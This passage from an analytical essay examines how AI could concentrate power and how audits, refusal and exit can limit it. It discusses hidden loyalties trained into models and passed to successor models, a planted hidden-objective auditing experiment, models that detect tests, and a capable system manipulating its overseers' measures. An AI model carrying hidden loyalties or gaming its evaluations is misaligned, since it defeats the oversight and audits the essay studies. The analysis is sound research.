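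Suppose a ruler orders the arrest of his opponents. The order needs 1,000 officials to draw up lists, issue warrants and run the cells, and it fails if 200 of them refuse, because too much of the work goes undone. The ruler now replaces half of them with AI systems that never refuse. Stopping the order still takes 200 refusals, but only 500 officials are left, so the share who have to refuse rises from 20% to 40%. With 250 officials left, it would be 80%. With fewer than 200, the order is carried out even if all of them refuse.

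If each official independently has a 25% chance of refusing, about 250 of the original 1,000 refuse and the order almost certainly fails. If only 500 officials remain, about 125 refuse and the order almost certainly succeeds, even though each official is as likely to refuse as before. The ruler can also choose whom to replace. If he knows which 250 would refuse, he can replace them first, so that none of the remaining officials would refuse.

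The result is different if AI helps officials without replacing them. If software makes each official ten times as productive, 100 people can do the work of 1,000. The order still fails if a fifth of the work goes undone, so 20 refusals are now enough to stop it, rather than 200. Rozenshtein reports something like this in the American armed forces, where 20 people using Project Maven, a program that analyses military video, do what once took 2,000. Each of the 20 matters more than any of the 2,000 did, but a commander who needs only 20 people can pick them for their loyalty.

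### Five ways to strengthen a president

Rozenshtein describes five mechanisms by which AI could concentrate power in the White House. Four of them enlarge what a president can do:

- AI-enabled attacks give him more frequent grounds for emergency powers.
- Automated surveillance and enforcement let him apply a law to everyone who breaks it.
- Machine-written messages, adjusted to each reader, let him drown out his critics.
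- Secret and inscrutable military systems act before Congress hears about it.

Replacing officials with AI would also remove their discretion, most clearly in law enforcement. Prosecutors and inspectors cannot pursue every breach, so they choose which to pursue, and American courts rarely review a decision not to prosecute. Congress wrote harsh penalties expecting officials to ignore trivial cases, but a single AI system could flag everyone who had overstayed a visa and send immigration officers after each of them. Rozenshtein concedes that such a system might also be more consistent and accurate than the officials it overrides.

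Propaganda was limited in a similar way. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, so the limit on a president was the cost of writers and airtime.

The fifth mechanism gives the president control over the executive branch. Engineers would train a model on his speeches, orders and posts, and agencies would run each memo and recommendation through it to check whether he would approve. A president can attend to perhaps 20 or 30 issues, but the model could produce a "presidential" view on many more, such as wetlands permits or organic food labelling. He would check a sample of its answers now and then to keep it accurate. In early 2025 the team known as the Department of Government Efficiency used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation. Meta could not refuse because Llama's weights are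 public. Rozenshtein infers that the same technology could search all employees' messages for signs of dissent.

He gave the lecture in October 2025, before the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of agencies at will. The ruling settled much of the legal question, but a president who can dismiss anyone still has to find out who is disobeying him. Monitoring software could plausibly do that. The model of the president's wishes is more doubtful, because if he has never had an opinion on wetlands, nobody can say whether the model's output reflects his wishes. The engineers who tune it might also end up with more control over the permits than he has.

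### Coups that need few accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the dependence argument to people who set out to seize power. Plotters normally have to recruit, and any recruit may report them. If each recruit has a 5% chance of doing so (an invented figure), a plot stays secret 36% of the time with 20 recruits and 86% of the time with 3.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could replace the missing recruits. The simplest is to build systems that are openly loyal to one leader. A head of state might have military AI trained to obey him personally, with no exception for unlawful orders, and it would then obey his orders to act against parliament. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, this would not count as a coup, because he already holds the office.

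Somebody could also train a hidden loyalty into an AI system, perhaps to a company executive or a foreign government. The system would behave as its buyers expect until the time came to act for that person or government. 80,000 Hours describes how a system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on if it helped to build its successors, so that AI used by the army might inherit it several generations later. Testers would have most trouble finding the loyalty if the company that planted it had much better AI than they did.

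Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable models and use them to plan, hack and persuade on a scale nobody else could match. This is more likely if AI takes over AI research and one developer pulls far ahead.

Military force is the weak point in these scenarios, because plotters would need more autonomous weapons than any army has today to hold a capital city against its own garrison. They may not need to defeat the garrison, though, since a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest to stay in barracks. 80,000 Hours also observes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. But past plotters needed the help of many people, so that record is a less reliable guide to how often coups would happen if AI removed that need.

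### Losing influence without a plotter

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, nobody need want to seize power, and everyone involved may be acting sensibly. They start with a company deciding whether a manager should approve each purchase. A rival lets AI approve purchases, works faster and takes the company's customers, so the company stops requiring a manager's approval too. Young people stop training for work they expect AI to do, which gives employers even more reason to automate.

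The effects then spread from the economy to the state. If taxes on wages bring in 70 of every 100 dollars of public revenue, a strike by half the workforce costs the treasury 35 dollars. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and wages bring in only 10, the same strike costs 5. The companies can also spend their growing profits on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their position by law. People might become richer and still lose most of their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

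Safeguards against a coup would not help here. An auditor who searched models for hidden loyalties, for example, would find none. It is also uncertain who would end up in charge. If the owners of AI companies did, power would have reconcentrated. But Kulveit and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that control passes to AI systems that no person effectively directs, in which case no person would hold the power that people had lost.

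Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out conflict. They contain many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow the decline, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks people will react to what they expect from AI, so the largest disruptions might come before the technology does, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money.

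If Jedlička is right about the timing, workers who expect to lose their jobs can strike while employers and governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist, and answered that the pressures in each part of society reinforce those in the others. That explains why resistance might fail, but not why there would be so little of it. Jedlička reasons from historical analogies and does not estimate how likely resistance is to succeed. Resistance could also backfire, since a government whose staff have become unreliable has one more reason to automate their work.

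### Observations, extrapolations and scenarios

These accounts mix claims of very different standing.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| A government team used a language model to sort employees' replies | Observed |
| Small teams with AI do some work that once took many people | Observed in a few tasks |
| AI will do most of the work of officials and soldiers | Extrapolated from recent progress |
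| Governments will neglect citizens whose taxes they no longer need | Extrapolated from incentives, with mixed evidence from oil states |
| Hidden loyalties pass from one military model to the next | Scenario |
| A few executives quietly control the world's main decisions by 2035 | Scenario, from 80,000 Hours' story about an invented company |

The argument depends mostly on the extrapolation about work, and forecasts of when AI could do all human work are unstable. In one survey, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047, but when asked when it would be able to automate every human occupation, they gave 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

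Each premise needs its own evidence, as Sienicki and Sienicki require, and doubt about any of them makes the conclusion less likely. If each of the four has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a chance of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. That is far from certain, but it is a high risk for such a serious harm.

### When the agent understands the principal better

Delegating to AI also raises an extreme form of the problem of the better-informed agent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who makes enough effort can learn what her agent knows. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers the case where no effort is enough, because the agent is a superintelligent system that understands its overseers far better than they understand it. If the principal learns the facts in 1% of cases and the agent in 99%, the agent's choice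 prevails 98% of the time.

Rost observes that separate checks on an institution can fail together. Even if a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can question the governor, compare inflation with the target and replace the governor at the end of the term. These checks work separately, so one may catch an abuse that another misses. But each depends on overseers who can judge the bank's performance. If overseers could not judge the performance of a far more capable agent, all three checks would tend to miss the same abuses, much as agencies that share a model tend to make the same mistakes.

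Rost separates opacity, where people cannot see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they can read every step and still not follow it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing defendants, if the judges received warnings about its limits. Nobody outside the company that made COMPAS could see how it weighed its inputs, because the company claimed this was a trade secret. Disclosure would have solved that problem, but it would not solve incomprehensibility.

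People could then judge the system only by its results, as patients judge a surgeon. Rost doubts that this would work for long, since a sufficiently capable system could influence the measures people use to assess it. No such system exists, and Rost assumes there would be only one, which would at least try to carry out its mandate. Rost accepts that several systems checking one another might do better.

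*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that a ruler with too much to read can lose control in practice, even without superintelligent AI. Its examples come from imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide while the people around them controlled what they saw. Late in the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and after that nobody contradicted him. Under the Tang, eunuchs who carried urgent military messages came to decide which reports reached the emperor first. Ming secretaries drafted replies for the emperor to approve in red ink, and approving a draft took much less effort than writing a new one.

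Language models tend to agree with their users, and they can now select which documents an official reads and write the first draft. An official with 200 files to review may approve nearly every draft and still take the blame for any mistakes.

Niu also tested whether digital administration hides failures, using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's online public services improved, a public database was less likely to record any AI incident there in the following year. A rise of 0.1 on the United Nations' 0-to-1 scale for online services was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in that likelihood. The estimate is based on 80 observations and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. A second method gives a statistically significant result but uses only six of the countries. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot show whether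 a government prevented failures or hid them.

The paper also uses Robodebt as an example of software that insulated ministers from a policy's consequences, but senior officials did much of the concealing themselves.

### Limited delegation under administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law for rules that could also apply to AI. Congress must give an agency a clear principle to follow, and the agency must consider the evidence, give its real reasons and let the people affected comment. Courts can check whether the agency did these things even when they cannot judge whether its decision, such as a limit on a chemical, is correct. Some decisions, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military, might stay entirely with people.

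Caputo applies this to the risk threshold above which a developer must test a model more thoroughly. An AI system could do the research and propose a threshold under written guidance, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. Caputo also suggests that people might one day oversee AI better than they oversee agencies, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which nobody can do with an official.

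The proposal is sensible for tasks whose results people can check. A company that lets AI decide where to look for faults in its models can count the faults the AI finds. The proposal is weaker where the stated reasons are the only evidence, since a system that writes fluent reasons may have reached its decision in some other way. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary. Administrative law has done little to help Congress take power back from presidents, so anyone borrowing its procedures would need to add an expiry date.

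### The people a ruler would still need

Even if AI replaces every desk job, police officers will still be able to refuse to make arrests until robots can make them instead. AI also depends on data centres, which need electricity, chips and technicians. Some laws reserve decisions for people. Medicare, for example, requires a clinician to approve any refusal of coverage. A ruler who controls the legislature can repeal such laws, but that takes time and attracts attention.

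These bottlenecks leave some people able to refuse orders, though not the same people as before. An order that once depended on 50,000 clerks might depend on 50 engineers. Each engineer could do more damage by walking out than a clerk could, but there would be few enough of them for the ruler to watch, bribe or threaten them all.

Competition between developers makes exclusive access less likely. According to 80,000 Hours, more companies might keep up with the leaders if progress depended less on expensive training and more on the computing power used to run a model. But competition doesn't restore the power clerks had to block a ruler's orders by refusing to carry them out. It may even help the ruler, because if one supplier refuses an order, the ruler can try another.

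AI could also strengthen the institutions that restrain rulers. A congressional committee with a good model could read a million agency emails in a day, and a judge could test a technical claim without relying on the government's experts. Rozenshtein wants Congress to restore its Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995, and wants courts to have their own experts. But even a good model is no use to a committee that cannot get the emails, and a president can classify records and veto bills that would open them.

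### Models that refuse unlawful orders

If AI takes over officials' work, developers could try to design the AI to be able to refuse orders, as officials can. In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks the model to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic makes the request.

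Such refusals would differ from people's because copies of one model respond much alike, so either nearly all of them would refuse an order or nearly all would carry it out. A ruler could also try an order on a private copy in a thousand different wordings and then use the one that works, whereas an army officer would remember the first attempt and might report it. And whoever holds the model's weights can train it not to refuse, as Perplexity did when it removed the censorship from DeepSeek's R1. The safeguard therefore works only if the ruler depends on a supplier who keeps the weights and is willing to say no. Rozenshtein adds that nobody yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means, when judges themselves disagree about it.

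A more political objection is that letting models refuse orders gives developers a veto over elected governments. Voters did not choose the company that decides which orders its model will reject, and a mistaken refusal during an attack could lead to deaths. Military law provides a partial answer. Soldiers must disobey manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but they may not refuse to fight in a lawful war because they think it unwise. A model could follow a similarly narrow rule, published in advance, with courts to settle disputes.

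The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a version of this question in 2026. Anthropic held one of the contracts the Pentagon had awarded to AI companies in July 2025. Its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. It said it had no plans for either use, and that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

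The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Within hours OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, under what it said were similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law while it considered the case.

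In this case a company refused through its contract, and no model had to disobey anyone. The government threatened the company with far more than the loss of one contract, and other suppliers will have noticed. The Pentagon reasonably argued that a private firm should not decide what the army may do, but "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit where the law does not yet address what the technology can do. American agencies can already buy location data on citizens from commercial brokers, often without a warrant, and AI makes it practical to analyse all of it. Congress could write the two prohibitions into law, which would bind every supplier and take the decision away from both Anthropic and the Pentagon.

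## How outsiders verify what power-holders do

If Congress banned the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance, the ban would achieve little unless outsiders could check whether officials obeyed it. Any limit on power has this problem, because the people it restrains usually know far more about their own conduct than outsiders do.

### Access, competence, independence and publication

Suppose the members of the allotment association want to know what their committee agreed with the bank. They need access to the loan agreement and someone competent to read it, since most gardeners won't understand a clause about early repayment. That person must also be independent, because an accountant who hopes for more work from the committee may describe a bad deal as normal. Finally, the members have to hear the result, because they learn nothing from a damning report if only the committee receives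 it.

Verification fails if outsiders lack access to records, if the checker isn't independent, or if the findings are kept from the people affected. In the Horizon case, the people who ran British post offices had no access to Fujitsu's records, so even an excellent accountant could have checked little. The American energy company Enron gave its auditor, the leading accounting firm Arthur Andersen, offices in its headquarters. But Andersen earned 25 million dollars from auditing Enron in 2000 and another 27 million from other services. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. In Australia, government lawyers advised against Robodebt's income averaging before the scheme began, but the people who received the debts didn't know about that advice.

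### When misconduct stops paying

People who weigh up the consequences of breaking a rule will keep to it if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that they are caught and punished, F is the penalty and G is what they gain. The economist Gary Becker built his 1968 analysis of crime on a comparison of this kind. The four parts of verification all affect p:

p = a × c × i × u

Here *a* is the chance that an auditor sees the relevant evidence, *c* is the chance that the auditor then understands it, *i* is the chance that the report is honest, and *u* is the chance that the report reaches someone who acts on it.

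A hypothetical factory saves $200,000 a year by switching off its filters and would pay $1 million if caught. Its managers will keep the filters on if p, the chance of being caught, is above 20%. If catching the factory takes four steps and each has an 80% chance of success, p is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the expected penalty of $410,000 exceeds the saving. Suppose the factory then chooses and pays its own auditor, and the chance of an honest report, one of the four steps, falls to 10%. Then p drops to about 5% and the expected penalty to $51,000, so the managers profit by cheating. The legislature would have to raise the penalty to almost $4 million to deter them again.

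A higher penalty costs the state less than better auditing, but a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and judges hesitate to ruin people over a breach that was unlikely to be detected. The condition is also of little use for predicting the behaviour of people who don't calculate, such as an official who may break the law whatever the risk because he believes he is saving the country.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

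Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative. The test covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 moved to the new system and the rest kept the old one, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes.

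Plants in the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor's flat fee came from a central pool and was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit, sometimes without taking a reading. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants responded by cutting emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. In 2015 the state's pollution regulator introduced random assignment for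 all such audits.

The deterrence condition applies to auditors too, which helps explain the result. Suppose an auditor who reports a breach loses a client worth 1,000 dollars, and a false report has a 5% chance of discovery. The auditor then has a reason to be honest only if discovery would cost more than 20,000 dollars. But if someone other than the plant picks next year's auditor, a false report gains the auditor nothing, and even rare checks are enough to deter it unless the plant offers a bribe. Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

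### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, describes an experiment in 608 villages on Java, Indonesia, that were given money to build roads (J-PAL, *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*). Government auditors normally checked about 4% of projects. Before building began, a random group of villages learned that auditors would definitely check their projects. In other randomly chosen villages, organisers invited hundreds of residents to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some residents also received anonymous comment forms.

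Engineers measured theft by digging into the finished roads, estimating the quantity and price of everything used, and comparing their totals with the official accounts. In villages that expected the usual 4% chance of an audit, about 28% of the spending was missing. Making an audit certain cut this share by about eight percentage points. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that, by its calculations, the audits more than paid for themselves.

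Inviting residents had little effect on average, reducing missing wages but not missing materials. A labourer who has not been paid knows it and loses his own money, so he has good reason to speak up. When a contractor lays too little gravel, few can tell and each villager loses only a little, so Olson's theory would predict that villagers stay silent.

About a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain to be audited, presumably because auditors could overlook thin gravel and audits rarely led to prosecution. Relatives of the officials in charge also got more project jobs in audited villages, perhaps because the officials were replacing a benefit that auditors looked for with one that they tended to ignore.

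### What transfers to other institutions

The finding about independence should apply widely, because auditors of hospitals or AI companies also want to keep their clients. Checking some of the auditor's work should be useful in those fields too. Olken's results suggest announcing an audit before the conduct it covers, and relying on ordinary members mainly to catch abuses they can each see and feel.

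But both experiments relied on agreed measurements, such as putting a probe in a chimney or digging a hole in a road, that a second engineer could repeat with much the same result. There is no comparable way to measure whether an AI model is safe, so a back-check might reveal only that two experts disagree. Gujarat could also assign auditors by lottery among hundreds of plants, whereas only a few companies develop the most capable AI, and an auditor may need months to learn how one of them works. Finally, Gujarat's regulator was separate from the plants, but when a government audits its own ministries, whoever runs the central pool may answer to the same people as the ministry under investigation.

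### The double black box

Secret government work lacks most of the conditions that made these experiments succeed. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes the outer box as the secrecy that surrounds national security and the inner one as an AI system whose workings people struggle to understand. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) notes that security agencies are racing to adopt AI and do most of this work in classified settings.

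An intelligence agency might use a model to rank people for surveillance. A senator on the intelligence committee has the clearance to ask for the model but could not interpret it. A university researcher might be able to test it but has no clearance. Secrecy keeps outsiders from examining the model and publishing what they find, and the model's opacity keeps them from understanding it, so a reform that addresses only one of these problems leaves them unable to judge the ranking. The intelligence officers who use the model may not understand it either, so they could honestly assure the senator that it works and be wrong.

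Outsiders also have to trust power-holders about what needs to be secret. In 1953 the US Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in the crash. The Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment, and the justices accepted this without reading the report. It became public decades later, and it described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the equipment.

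In 2023 Deeks suggested that Congress might regulate the riskiest uses of AI in national security the way it regulates covert action. The president must approve covert action in writing and report it to the intelligence committees. A written approval at least identifies who is responsible. But the committees would still need people who can evaluate a model, and they could tell voters very little about what they learned.

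### Four ways to check an AI system

When an institution uses a model to make decisions, such as a tax agency choosing whom to investigate, an auditor can look inside the model, test how it behaves, read the records of its use, or confirm that a particular model produced a particular decision. Each of these checks is a poor substitute for the others.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
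|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the model | Which inputs it uses, and sometimes signs of a hidden objective | How officials use its output |
| Testing its behaviour | How it treats cases the auditor has chosen | How it treats cases unlike those |
| Checking records of use | Which taxpayers it flagged, and how often officials disagreed | Anything the agency did not record |
| Proving which system decided | That the approved model produced this result from this input | Whether the model is fair or the input true |

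Auditors of an AI system have good reason to ask for more access than a user gets. In early 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it failed. The experiment covered one model with one planted fault, so it doesn't establish how often inspection works.

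If an auditor tests n independent cases and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the tax model might still be wrong about one person in a thousand. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Some language models can now also tell when they are probably being tested.

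Records show what happened outside the test, such as whether officials ever rejected the model's suggestions. An agency could alter these records later. To make changes detectable, each entry can include a hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from the entry before it, and a court can keep a copy of the latest hash. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to change every later hash, and an auditor will see that the latest one no longer matches the court's copy. This method can't detect decisions that the agency never recorded.

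The agency might also show the auditor one model and use another. To rule this out, it could publish a hash of the approved model's weights, and a secure chip could sign a statement that a model with that hash produced a given result. Zero-knowledge proofs can confirm the same thing without revealing the weights, but they still take a great deal of computation for large models. Someone denied a benefit could use such a proof to show that the agency used an unapproved model, but it would not help them if the approved model was the problem.

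### Who hires AI's auditors

Illinois is the first American state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes its terms. It covers companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. From 2028, each company must hire an auditor with proven technical expertise to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must also meet specific criteria for independence, including a financial one, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

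The audit may be less demanding than it sounds, because the rules a company must follow include a safety framework that it writes itself. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, but a company could pass easily by setting lax thresholds. The fines are also small relative to revenue. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, while even the smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day. A single $3 million fine would not deter a company that would lose $10 million by delaying a launch, even if it were certain to be caught. But the attorney general might pursue several violations at once, and a bad report could drive away customers, so the overall deterrent is probably stronger than a single fine.

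The industry's main objection concerns auditors' competence. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet's concern about standards is reasonable, but the 2028 date leaves some time to write them. Congress might also stop the audits before they begin, because the proposed FRONTIER Act would limit the outside auditing that states may require.

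A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report auditors' misconduct. Such a register makes bad auditors easier to identify, but the organisation being audited can still choose the auditor it expects to be most lenient.

At the federal level, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reduced its terms to "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

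- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and sees that the company fixes any problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is voluntary and doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who may act as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest, so an evaluator could help design a company's safety controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord's text does leave these points undefined. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the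 end of 2026 and to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Anthropic also promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. An evaluator who is there every week can see how a model develops and ask about a test that staff quietly dropped. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. American nuclear power stations have had on-site inspectors since the late 1970s, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs them and moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch.

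| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's experiment | The researchers, by lottery | A central pool | Not the plant |
| Nuclear inspectors | The regulator | The regulator, largely from industry fees | The regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer, which must then find another |
| California's AB 1405 | The organisation under audit | That organisation | That organisation |
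| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, unless it agrees otherwise | No law settles this | The developer can withdraw access |

All four AI arrangements largely let the audited organisation choose its auditor, as Gujarat's old system did. AI companies' auditors may lie less often than Gujarat's did, since large accounting firms have reputations to protect, and Enron's auditor, Andersen, collapsed within a year of the company's bankruptcy. But a false report puts an auditor's reputation at risk only if somebody can discover it, and none of these arrangements clearly requires anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

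### Captured auditors and security secrets

Critics of auditing can argue that letting the state choose auditors only changes who captures them. A regulator may favour the industry, or a government may send hostile auditors to punish a company that has defied it. AI developers have reason to worry about this after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. This danger is a good reason to divide the work. A state could admit auditors to a list by published criteria and assign them by lot, while a separate body repeats some of their tests. Anyone who wanted a false report would then have to influence several bodies without knowing in advance which auditor would get the job. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge the large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the law, and a similar fee could pay the auditors.

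Publishing a full report can do harm, because it might explain how to steal a model's weights or describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. Governments have the same worry about weapons and surveillance. Illinois therefore allows redactions, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that the attorney general and the emergency management agency receive the full report. The developer prepares the public version, but officials who have read both can tell whether the developer removed a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

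Arms control inspectors can verify some claims without learning the secrets behind them. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could hold a neutron detector near an object on a missile to confirm that it was not a nuclear warhead, without seeing how the object was built. This worked because the question was narrow and had a yes-or-no answer. The safety of a military AI model is too broad a question for such a test. But an inspector could publicly confirm that an agency used the model it had declared, or that a person had approved every strike in its records, and keep everything else about the system secret.

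## How exit and collective refusal limit power

People can learn from an honest audit what a power-holder did, but he may carry on unless they can withdraw something he needs. They can do this individually by leaving or together by refusing to cooperate.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared the ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can exit, as when a customer changes banks, or use voice, his term for complaining and campaigning from inside. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives them more reason to complain. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though lorries were taking its long-distance freight. The merchants most likely to protest had switched to lorries, and the government covered the railway's losses, so its managers were under little pressure to improve.

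### The price of leaving

Let h be what an institution's abuse costs a member each year, c the yearly cost of leaving, and d the yearly amount by which the institution was better than the best alternative before the abuse began. The member leaves when

h > c + d

Suppose an institution's members have an equally good alternative, but leaving costs each of them 300 a year. Abuse that costs each member 250 a year drives nobody out, because leaving would save 250 and cost 300. If the only alternative is worse by 500 a year, the institution can take up to 800 a year from each member before anyone leaves.

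Members usually differ in how easily they can leave. Suppose an institution has 1,000 members, whose costs of leaving range evenly from 0 to 600 a year. If it takes 300 a year from each, half leave and it collects 150,000 from the rest, which is the most it can get. If a new law halves everyone's cost of leaving, the institution does best by taking 150 from each, and it collects 75,000. The law also benefits the members who stay, since they each pay half as much as before.

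The threat of exit does not protect people who stay if the institution can tell who is unlikely to leave. British home and motor insurers used to raise prices for customers who renewed year after year, while offering discounts to new ones. The regulator banned this from January 2022.

### When the critics leave first

Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. If a state school gets worse, the parents who would have kept complaining to the head teacher may move their children to a private school, leaving behind parents who notice less or cannot pay.

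Members who leave the allotments can make the committee safer from challenge. Calling a general meeting requires signatures from 200 members. Suppose 250 of the 600 would sign, but 80 of the angriest find plots elsewhere. The other 170 are 30 signatures short, and the committee can rent the empty plots to newcomers who never knew the old rules.

Governments have deliberately used exit to remove critics. East Germany expelled prominent critics, and from the 1960s it released more than 30,000 political prisoners to West Germany in return for payment. In 1989, however, exit encouraged protest. After Hungary opened its border with Austria, tens of thousands of East Germans left, which showed everyone else how weak the government had become. Protesters in Leipzig began to chant "We're staying here". Hirschman concluded in 1993 that exit and voice had worked together. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung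 Kim compared East German counties in a 2003 article and found that higher emigration was associated with more protest up to a point and less beyond it, probably because heavy emigration broke up the networks of friends who protested together.

The threat of exit helps critics most when leaving is possible but unpleasant. If 150 allotment holders who each pay 400 a year threaten to leave over a broken pump, and nobody is waiting for their plots, the committee risks losing 60,000 a year and should agree to a repair costing 40,000. The threat is worthless if the committee knows the holders have nowhere else to go. If leaving is easy, they may go without complaining, and the committee won't learn that the pump was the reason.

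### How users left Steem

Steem is a blockchain that stores the posts and votes of a social media site, Steemit. Its users left together in 2020, after one buyer gained control of its elections. Token holders elect 20 "witnesses", who add new records to the chain and decide which version of the software it runs. As in the blockchain organisations described earlier, holders with more tokens have more voting power.

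The voting rules favoured the largest bloc. According to *SteemOps* (2021), a study of the network's records, each user could vote for up to 30 witnesses. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) adds that each vote carried the weight of all the user's locked-up tokens, plus those of anyone who had named the user as proxy. A side with 30 million tokens could therefore place all 20 of its candidates above those of a side with 28 million. If each token had counted for only one candidate, the larger side would have won about ten seats.

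In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, bought the company that ran Steemit. The purchase gave him 30% of all Steem tokens, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on blockchain organisations. The company's previous managers had said they would not vote with these tokens, but Sun had made no such promise. Steem's witnesses changed the software to freeze his holding.

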